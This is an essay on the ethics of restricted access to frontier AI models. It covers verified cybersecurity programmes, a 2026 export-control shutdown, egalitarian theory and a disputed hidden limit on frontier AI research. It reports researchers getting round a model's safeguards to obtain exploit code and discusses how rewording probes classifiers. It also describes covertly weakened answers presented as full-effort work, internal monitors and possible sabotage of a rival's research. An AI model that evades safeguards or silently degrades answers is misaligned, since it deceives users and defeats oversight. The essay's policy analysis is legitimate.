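Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In June it added about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those with access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

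Security workers can now apply for access themselves. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, all of which include Mythos models. OpenAI has renamed its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that suspected flaws are real |
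| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, including writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but only on some models |
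| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and access to specialised security models |

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the planned work. Organisations also give their business registration details. For Red Team Access, they must run background checks on staff and supply evidence of their expertise, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, election interference or mass destruction of data.

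Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes similar identity checks at OpenAI. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use their accounts. OpenAI decides whom to admit based on identity, risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An honest applicant could therefore be rejected because her work seems less useful to others.

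Anthropic developed a biology programme with the US government. In August 2026, its publicly available Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and Anthropic had only just enrolled the programme's first participants. Researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2's advanced biology capabilities. The two programmes are separate, so a security expert whom Anthropic trusts to write attack code still faces the ordinary limits on biology.

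Neither company's account of its current programmes gives the number of people admitted. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

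### Whom the checks leave out

A developer can defend unequal access by arguing that anyone may complete the check required for full access, but this does not address the objection of a customer who was never able to complete it.

Restricting access by region excludes some honest people. Daybreak covers only some regions, and OpenAI cannot approve anyone whose account is outside them. Country rules can also fail to stop the people they target. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy some of Claude's abilities, according to The Next Web (2026). Those accounts had ordinary access, without the stronger checks that verified users face. Still, a rule that well-funded companies can evade places a heavy burden on honest people for the protection it gives.

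Other users are excluded because they do not belong to an organisation. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but not for the higher tiers, even if she is better at testing systems than the employees of a large firm. The safety reason for this is that an organisation can supervise its staff, control their devices and confirm that the owner of a system has agreed to a test. But this is a reason to require supervision, which a developer could also arrange by letting independent researchers work under an approved organisation.

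Money also affects who gets access, although OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees it. At Anthropic, an in-house team applying for Red Team Access can prove its organisation's commitment to security with a recognised certificate or by having paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. A large bank can do either easily. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. These requirements make fraud harder, but they also favour people who could already afford to get certified.

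Verified access can increase the advantage of those who have it. ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, told SecurityBrief that its teams could now reason about attacks in as much depth as an attacker would. This may help it win customers from competitors. Public credit for finding a recent flaw can also help a testing firm qualify for Red Team Access, and a firm that already has a strong model will find more flaws, so early admission could help a firm stay ahead for years.

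OpenAI's main response has been to share the benefits of its models more widely than access to them. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI said that too many defenders still lacked access to its strongest models. It now lets approved companies, such as Accenture and Cisco, use the models to protect their customers, who don't get access themselves. A hospital can therefore be safer without access to the models, but it has to hire one of the approved companies, which strengthens those companies' position.

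Some organisations cannot afford that. OpenAI has also announced a pilot that gives local governments and water systems access to Daybreak, training and practical help. It is running the pilot with a group that already shares security information with thousands of public bodies, including schools and public hospitals.

These objections mostly support wider and better checks on who can use the model, because the people left out want to use it themselves. An independent researcher gains little if Anthropic takes Mythos away from Microsoft. She would have a stronger case for limiting everyone if approved firms used the model mainly to take her clients, but they also use it to repair software that she and everyone else use.

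### Complaints about restricting Mythos

OpenAI criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos in April 2026, then restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders at the end of the month. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) quotes a TechCrunch headline mocking the reversal and interprets the change of policy as a sign that the industry had stopped arguing about whether restricted access was necessary. That interpretation is too generous, since competing companies can agree on a policy that gives both more control over customers. But the reversal does make OpenAI's earlier criticism less persuasive.

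In June, Anthropic replied to the broader complaint that too few defenders had the model. It wanted to release similar capabilities to everyone, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. Until such safeguards existed, it would give priority to organisations that protect large numbers of people. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the chosen companies did not deserve access, because Anthropic chose them for the sake of the people who depend on their software. It is less convincing to the maintainer of a small but widely used program who had no way to apply.

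OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) makes a similar case for limiting only some users. It says that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that the level of access should depend on trust and safeguards. The fairness objection then becomes that the company may misjudge which users to trust.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved him instantly. OpenAI refused him even though he had passed its identity check, and its support staff told him they could do nothing. He suspected a software fault. His case shows that two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same person, though not how common such refusals are.

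OpenAI has made errors in the other direction too. It removed access from some individuals after correcting a technical problem in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. Both companies would treat applicants more fairly if they gave reasons for refusals, though attackers could use detailed reasons to learn how to pass.

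### The debate over selective lockdown

Governments faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. Savulescu and Cameron (2020) argued in *Why lockdown of the elderly is not ageist* that governments could end the general lockdown but keep elderly people isolated for a time. Lockdown was meant to prevent deaths and stop hospitals from being overwhelmed, and elderly people were far more likely to need hospital care. In one study from China, 18.4% of infected people over 80 needed it, compared with about 1% of those in their twenties.

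Savulescu and Cameron compared locking down only the elderly to screening women but not men for breast cancer. Both policies treat groups differently because of a relevant difference in risk. Elderly people would have to stay at home under either a selective or a general lockdown, so confining young people too would take away their freedom without helping the elderly. Savulescu and Cameron called this levelling down and thought it morally repugnant. In an earlier version on a BMJ blog, they wrote that levelling down had nothing to be said in its favour.

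They thought a difference in risk justified restricting only some people if the benefits were proportionately greater than the harm of treating people unequally. They opposed isolating ethnic minorities at higher risk, partly because that risk often came from social disadvantage, which isolation would make worse. Men were also at higher risk, but the difference was too small to justify locking all of them down.

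In *Lockdown and levelling down*, Jonathan Hughes denies that a general lockdown was levelling down. He points out that carers visit elderly people and that elderly people sometimes leave home. If young people also stay at home, fewer of these contacts are infectious. Infections may also fall faster, so that everyone can go out sooner. Elderly people would therefore gain in absolute terms. Hughes adds that the priority view could justify a general lockdown even if its total harms exceeded its benefits, because the benefits would go to people who were worse off.

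Lawrence and Harris (2021) objected to selection itself, calling it unnecessary, cruel and discriminatory, and argued that elderly people might suffer more from isolation than others would. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) goes further and defends levelling down. It argues that sharing the restriction expresses a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this commitment sometimes outweighs improvements in welfare. It adds that some of the interests free movement serves are not important enough to pursue at the cost of equality, and that it is a real loss if elderly people have to suffer alone.

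Hughes's argument is the more secure of the two because it doesn't depend on equality having special value. But Savulescu and Cameron had not ruled out the 2024 argument. They noted that airports scan everyone, even an 82-year-old woman who is almost certainly not a terrorist, to avoid stigmatising particular groups. They called this levelling down but accepted that people often give up a good deal for the symbolic value of equality. If universal scanning spares innocent people from stigma, someone gains from it. Their real objection to a general lockdown was that it burdened people much more than an airport scan does.

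### Where the parallel holds

Hughes's point about carers has a close equivalent in AI, because verified access lets more misuse reach outsiders just as selective lockdown lets more infection reach the elderly. Moving from B to C gives outsiders 5 points, so it is not levelling down, and neither is a general lockdown if it makes elderly people safer. In both cases, those who favour selection can reply that the gain is too small to justify what others lose, or that there are other ways to achieve it, such as protecting care homes better or improving developers' checks.

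The comparison also explains why some uniform limits seem acceptable. If a model tells everyone less about the weapons used in past attacks, most users lose little, just as passengers lose little from an airport scan. Making historians prove their identity to avoid that loss would be excessive. A vaccine researcher who cannot use a model for her work loses much more, like a young person who loses a job in lockdown.

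But verified access restricts users to protect other people. Savulescu and Cameron thought their strongest argument was that isolation would benefit the elderly people it restricted. Ordinary users who fail a security check get no such benefit. They are more like a young man whom airport staff pick out for extra screening, and Savulescu and Cameron recognised that he has nothing to gain from it. The argument for restricting only some users must therefore rely on the protection of others, or on the fact that a uniform limit would restrict those users anyway.

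Verified access to Mythos also restricts nearly everyone, whereas selective lockdown would have restricted a minority. The restriction therefore carries less stigma, since being an ordinary user suggests nothing bad about anyone, but the advantage of the small group with access is more visible.

The reply in the 2024 article also applies only partly to AI. An elderly person alone at home while her neighbours go to parties has lost something most people regard as basic. A user who cannot ask for attack code has lost much less, so the developer can treat him less equally and still show that it respects him. Some interests in keeping full access are also as important as any in the lockdown debate, because a researcher may need the full model to develop a treatment. Restricting everyone is easier to defend when specialists want full access mainly for convenience.

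Officials can check a person's age much more easily than a company can check someone's intentions. Savulescu and Cameron said that even a useful proxy becomes unjust, other things being equal, once a more accurate one is available. By that standard, developers should not judge trust by the size of an applicant's employer or by nationality, the test the US government set in June 2026, when they could examine the applicant's work.

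### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report and feared hostile users could do the same.

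At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available.

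The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build the nationality checks it lacked. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many businesses also build AI models into their own software, so the person who benefits from an answer may never log in to Anthropic. An American company's programming tool might send requests to Fable for an engineer in India or a foreign national in the company's American office. Anthropic would have needed its customers to check the nationality of their staff and contractors, and to change software that chose a model automatically.

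Anthropic complied but objected. It said that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could check the comparison with other models.

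Access returned in stages, starting with selected users. On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported. These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The public still had no access to Fable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI said it would initially release its new GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners.

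The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored that model only to a group of US organisations and was still discussing access for the others with the government.

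### What each position implies about the shutdown

The shutdown resembles levelling down when compared with the order as written. The order denied access to foreign nationals but would have let Americans keep theirs. Anthropic cut off Americans too, which did not benefit foreign nationals. The company was trying to obey the law, not to make its customers equal, but its motive does not affect whether this was levelling down.

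Before the order, both Americans and foreigners could use Fable, so the shutdown left them as equal as they had been, but without the model. Anthropic prevented an inequality that the order would have created. If the method was dangerous, the shutdown might also have protected outsiders by stopping Americans from using it. But it took Mythos away from people who were repairing software.

Someone who accepts the levelling-down objection would see nothing good in the Americans' loss as such. Someone who holds the priority view would see nothing good in it either, unless it protected somebody. Both can still accept Anthropic's decision, since a company that cannot apply an order to only some users may have to choose between stopping everything and breaking the law.

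Temkin's egalitarianism implies that the shutdown was better in one respect than the order as written, though not necessarily overall. Nobody chooses where to be born, and it seems unfair for a foreign engineer to lose a tool that her equally deserving American colleague keeps. Broome's theory gives a similar result for paying customers. If their claims were equally strong, Anthropic treated them fairly relative to one another but satisfied none of their claims.

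A deontic egalitarian would direct the complaint at the government, because it singled out foreign nationals. On this view, the foreign engineer could ask the government to lift the order, but not ask Anthropic to disable her colleague's account. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. A further objection is that developers should not keep for themselves what they withhold from others.

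The case for limits as protection depends on how dangerous the method was. If it was as harmless as Anthropic's tests suggest, there was little reason for either the order or the shutdown. If it was seriously dangerous, the shutdown made more sense than the order, because the method would work just as well for an American criminal. In that case, a short pause for everyone while Anthropic repaired the safeguards would be a reasonable way to protect outsiders.

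Supporters of selective limits would object most to using nationality as the test. It excluded foreign companies that had already passed Anthropic's checks and that protected software used by millions of people, yet it allowed access to Americans whom nobody had checked. The partial return on 26 June was closer to what these supporters want, since it began with organisations that defend important systems. But the government approved only American organisations, so a foreign water company could meet every security requirement and still have to wait.

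## The objection that those who set the limits keep the full model

Under the June export order, Anthropic's American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the company had disabled both for every customer. Milder versions of this imbalance are normal. A uniform limit applies to everyone who uses the deployed model, but the developer's staff usually keep the unrestricted version, and partners and government agencies sometimes have it too. Some critics conclude that a limit on "all users" widens inequality because it restricts the public but not the people who set it.

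### Adding the developer to the count

The four-policy example left the developer out. Suppose its staff are a fourth group, with a welfare level of 110 under every policy because they always have the full model. The table shows the total amount by which the other groups fall below the best-off group, first without the developer and then with it.

| Policy | Summed shortfalls without the developer | Summed shortfalls with the developer |
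|---|---|---|
| A: full capability for all | 89 | 119 |
| B: verified access | 75 | 120 |
| C: a uniform limit that works | 0 | 150 |
| D: a uniform limit that stops no misuse | 24 | 174 |

C is the most equal policy and A the least if the developer is left out, but counting the developer makes A the most equal and D the least. The exact figure of 110 doesn't matter, because as long as the developer is best off and keeps what it has, every point that another group loses adds a point of shortfall. Levelling down requires the better off to lose something, so the term doesn't fit a limit that spares the best-off group. Temkin could say that universal blindness is in one way fairer, but on this measure he could not say the same of policy D.

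Other measures give a different result, because few people work for the developer. Gustafsson's measure adds up the differences between every pair of people. With 1,000 people in each of the original groups and ten at the developer, the total is about 129 million under A and 1.5 million under C. By this measure, a working limit removes nearly all the inequality even though the developer exempts itself. C also raises outsiders from 36 to 60, so the objection does not weaken the argument from protection.

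Having a stronger model at work probably doesn't make an engineer's life much better. The developer mainly gains an advantage over other organisations. It can use the model to build the next one, and it decides what everyone else may do with the model. A dispute about this began on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June 2026 described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. Anthropic described a further limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. This limit covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems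 that carry out a model's initial training or designing specialised chips.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes at length the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The new safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and the company would make Fable itself less effective rather than have it fall back to another model. Anthropic might alter the prompt, use steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or apply fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also quotes an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully". A user could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer that looked like Fable's best work.

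Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have weakened around 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send much more traffic than the average customer. Customers had no way to check either of Anthropic's estimates.

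Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limit. In its Risk Report of February 2026, the company had worried that its progress might speed up other developers, who could build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. It repeats this concern in the revised version of its June *System Card* (2026) but says it is uncertain how severe the risk is. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical safeguard would also stop the developers most willing to break that rule.

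Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He argued that the frontier would therefore still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He added that Anthropic had benefited from others' openly published research.

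Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected more selectively in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, however frustrating they were, but asked why it had not used the same kind of filter for AI research.

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists "frontier_llm" among the possible refusal categories. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

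Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *11th June 2026*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, and that if rewording a request makes a refusal disappear, they learn how to get past the classifier. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release Fable sooner, with very few false positives.

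### Exclusion, competition and secrecy

The change satisfied only some of the critics, because their complaints differed. One complaint was about being excluded from a useful capability. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the model would give less help with the AI part of research into cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His objection resembles the vaccine researcher's complaint about biology limits, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic had also locked out its own staff.

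Making the safeguards visible does not answer this objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. The change may also have excluded more people. Anthropic warned when it announced the change that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A user whose harmless request would not have triggered the hidden limit might now get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

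The complaint about unfair competition depends on who keeps the full model. A rival laboratory might accept losing Fable's help if every laboratory went without similar help. It objects that a competitor wrote the rule and applies it to others while continuing to do the restricted work itself. If the fallback is visible, the rival knows when to look for another tool, but the competitor still has the better tool.

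Making the limit visible does answer the complaint about not being told, at least for future requests. Hiding a restriction can wrong people even when the restriction is legitimate. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to implement a new training technique, and the hidden limit weakens the code. She may conclude that the technique doesn't work and publish that result. If Fable had openly refused, she could have written the code herself. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry, that the limit would stop academics from measuring the model properly.

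Secrecy also affected people whose answers Anthropic never weakened. The 0.03% estimate counts requests, so it leaves out users who received full answers but had reason to distrust them. Anyone working near the boundary of frontier development had to wonder whether each disappointing answer had been weakened. Users also could not report false positives that were hidden from them, so Anthropic would have had less evidence about whether these were as rare as it believed.

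Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the policy and kept only individual uses of it secret. Volunteers in a drug trial similarly agree that they may unknowingly receive a placebo. But researchers ask volunteers for consent, whereas Anthropic put its warning deep in a technical document and left it out of the launch announcement's list of safeguards. Customers were also paying twice the price of Opus for Fable's extra ability.

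The secrecy was harder to defend because it applied only to people Anthropic suspected of frontier AI development. When the company suspected people of dangerous biology, it told them. Anthropic may have treated the two differently because it wanted to release the model quickly, but that is a commercial convenience. Lambert credited the company with a fast correction but wrote that the correction had not fully repaired the broken trust.

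### Relational equality

The complaint about competition is partly about power, which the welfare figures don't measure. Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* criticised egalitarians for focusing on compensation for bad luck. She argued that equality should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals. On this view, called relational equality, people can be equals without having the same amount of anything, provided each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the others by principles the others can accept.

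Someone can therefore be wronged without being worse off. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master chooses to be kind. Similarly, even if Anthropic's limit made every AI researcher safer by slowing a dangerous race, a relational egalitarian could object that one company decided which research they could do with the model and gave them no say. Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) makes the same kind of complaint about employers who hold wide power over their workers without having to answer to them.

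Relational egalitarians also have a good response to the levelling-down objection. They have no reason to take the full model from Anthropic's engineers just so that everyone has the same access. They want to remove or supervise a power that some people hold over others, and doing so benefits the people subject to that power.

How far the theory applies depends on how much power the developer has. A baker who refuses to sell someone a cake does not dominate that customer, who can go to another shop or do without. AI researchers could likewise use models from other companies or open models they run themselves. But Fable was the most capable public model when it was released, so switching meant using a weaker one, and that disadvantage grows as research comes to depend on such tools. Because the limit was hidden, users also did not know when they had a reason to leave, which weakened that option.

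Secret limits therefore raise a concern about power as well as honesty. A user who sees a refusal can complain, publicise it or take her work elsewhere. The protests of June 2026 changed Anthropic's policy in about a day, which suggests that the company was at least partly accountable. But this happened only because people had read page 13, and the company could still decide how much to concede.

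### Reasons for the developer to keep the full model

A developer has to test the unrestricted model to find out what it can do, whether it needs restrictions, and whether those restrictions work. Anthropic switched off the safeguards to measure Mythos 5's ability to attack software, and its biology tests used a version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its engineers also used automated attacks to improve the cybersecurity classifiers.

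This is a convincing reason for some staff to have access to the full model for some purposes, but it does not cover everything Anthropic uses the model for. The system card's examples of internal use include translating prompts for safety tests, but also adding an optional setting to a coding product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own codebase. Much of that code presumably helps the company build and sell products, which is the kind of advantage its competitors complain about.

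Anthropic made a broader argument for staying ahead in the February report. It said that a company at the frontier could develop safety practices under realistic commercial pressure, persuade rivals to adopt them and advise governments with more authority. It added that it did not think its position should be preserved at all costs. The argument has some force, since a developer that falls far behind has less influence. But any leading laboratory that trusts its own intentions could argue the same, so rivals have no reason from this argument to trust Anthropic in particular.

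A more commercial defence is that a seller owes nobody its best product. This answers the complaint about exclusion fairly well. On Broome's theory, it isn't unfair to deny people a capability they have no claim to, and most customers have no claim to help in building a competing model. Companies also commonly keep their best tools for themselves.

The argument that a seller may refuse to supply a product works less well against the other complaints. That right does not entitle the seller to supply a weakened version while letting the buyer think it is the real one. And if Anthropic's right to withhold the model is only a seller's right, the limit on AI development is a business decision and has no special authority as a safety measure. Ball argued that mixing business decisions with safety measures makes people more suspicious of safety measures in general, including ones that prevent serious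 harm.

The safety argument for exempting the developer is that spreading the capability could increase the risk to everyone. A careless rival that builds dangerous models faster endangers people who have no part in the competition. Anthropic also considered whether Claude might sabotage research at another AI company. It thought this unlikely but noted that it could monitor the model much less closely there than on its own premises, which is a real difference between the developer's use and a rival's.

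However, a limit based on this danger should depend on how careful each developer is. Anthropic's classifiers screened requests by subject, so a laboratory with excellent safeguards faced the same limits as one with none. A fairer rule would give access to other developers who showed that their safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic would be a poor judge of that, because it would be deciding how much to help its competitors.

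The argument also applies to Anthropic itself. If faster progress is dangerous, the leading developer's progress is dangerous too, and the February report acknowledged that acceleration might raise or lower risk overall. It could, for example, leave less time for safety research or preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The case is also weaker because Mythos 5, according to the June system card, was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A model that does neither can still help a rival, but sharing it is less dangerous if the help is small.

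Howard suggested reversing the exemption. Fortune (2026) quotes his proposal that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else has access. The frontier would still advance under this rule, although he thought the rule would stop it by definition. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and a rival's scores 90. The rival uses the leader's model to build one that scores 101 and takes the lead. It must then stop using its own model for research, but the former leader can use that model to reach 102. The rule would spread power more evenly and might slow each leader down, but it would also bring more developers close to the advancing frontier.

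### Outside checks on internal use

A relational egalitarian could accept the exemption if the developer had to answer to someone else for how it used the model. A published policy would not be enough, because outsiders would need to see how and why staff use the model, publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, and be able to stop a use they judged too dangerous. Competitors would also need a way to appeal a limit to someone other than the developer.

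Anthropic has some internal oversight. In February 2026, an automated supervisor based on Claude covered more than 90% of employees and checked at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Claude made for them. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week, and another Claude model screened out common false alarms. But the supervisor is designed to detect misbehavior by the model, so it is not designed to flag an engineer who uses a model that follows instructions to get further ahead of a rival. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version of its safety plans. These groups can hold management to account, but they are all part of Anthropic's own structure.

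Outside reviewers have seen some confidential material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the original review along with an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR did not necessarily think the risk was high, and its later testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with Anthropic's assessment. The review shows that an outsider can see private evidence and publicly disagree, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was treating its competitors fairly.

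Governments have been more concerned with models that developers plan to release. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to test future models before release, according to Tom's Hardware. That promise may not cover a model that stays inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Withholding it protects the public from misuse by customers but widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what anyone else can use.

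California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but developers do not need the state's approval before that use. Anthropic lists the Act among the regimes its safety framework follows. In a policy framework, Anthropic also proposes legal duties for developers that would cover automated research, and a government agency would review at least once a year which companies the duties apply to.

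Pressure for stronger control has also come from people who work with the unrestricted models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Anthropic had already written, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that an effective slowdown would probably be good. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, though it was less confident of this than before. A slowdown that bound every leading developer would answer much of the complaint about competition, because Anthropic would face the same restriction as its rivals.

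The export order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which showed that a government can already restrict a developer's own use of its models. But those employees had no better chance to contest the order than AI researchers had to contest Anthropic's hidden limit when it was introduced.

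## Who bears the loss when a limit applies to everyone

Anthropic expected its hidden limit on AI research to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most customers would never have encountered it, but a laboratory building its own model might have done so every day. Visible limits can affect users just as unevenly. A virology classifier applies to everyone, but a wedding planner loses almost nothing to it, while a virologist may lose most of what she wanted the model for.

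The four-policy example left this out by giving every group 60 points under policy C, the uniform limit that works. Real users differ in what they ask, how they phrase it and what else they can use. A specialist who relied heavily on the model might end up at 45 points instead of 60, below the ordinary users she used to be ahead of. The limit would then have replaced one inequality with another, so anyone who favours C because it makes users equal needs to know how much each group loses under it.

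### How Fable 5 reroutes a request

With both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, classifiers first check each request for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, distillation and a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development. Fable answers unless a classifier triggers, in which case Anthropic's apps run the same request on an Opus model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

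After Opus answers a flagged request, the conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. The classifier may then trigger a second time because the original request is still part of the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword it or send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

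Flagged requests can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before Fable has written anything. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops at that point. If Opus then answers, the customer pays for that answer separately, less a credit for part of the cost of switching. Anthropic chose to charge in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes, but a biologist whose request is flagged by mistake still pays for it.

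### What the average leaves out

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had blocked almost all biology so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

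People with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, benefited most. Healthcare workers could also get more help with clinical tasks. But Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not yet use Fable for biology research or drug development.

Both averages could be accurate even if the update helped no professional biologists. As a hypothetical example, suppose professional biologists start 400 of 100,000 sessions. At launch, 4,000 sessions trigger a fallback, 2,800 of them because of biology, and 380 of those 2,800 belong to the professionals. The update then removes 85% of the biology fallbacks, but none of the professionals'.

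| Users | Sessions | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biologists | 400 | 380 (95%) | 380 (95%) |
| Everyone else | 99,600 | 3,620 (3.6%) | 1,240 (1.2%) |
| All users | 100,000 | 4,000 (4.0%) | 1,620 (1.6%) |

The average fallback rate falls by more than half, while the biologists' rate stays at 95%. Biologists start 0.4% of sessions in both periods, but their share of fallbacks rises from under 10% to over 23%. A contractualist would look at the first row of the table and ignore the last.

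Anthropic's announcement of the next model, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the August improvement more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the biology safeguards trigger on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. By that description, the figure doesn't cover professional research.

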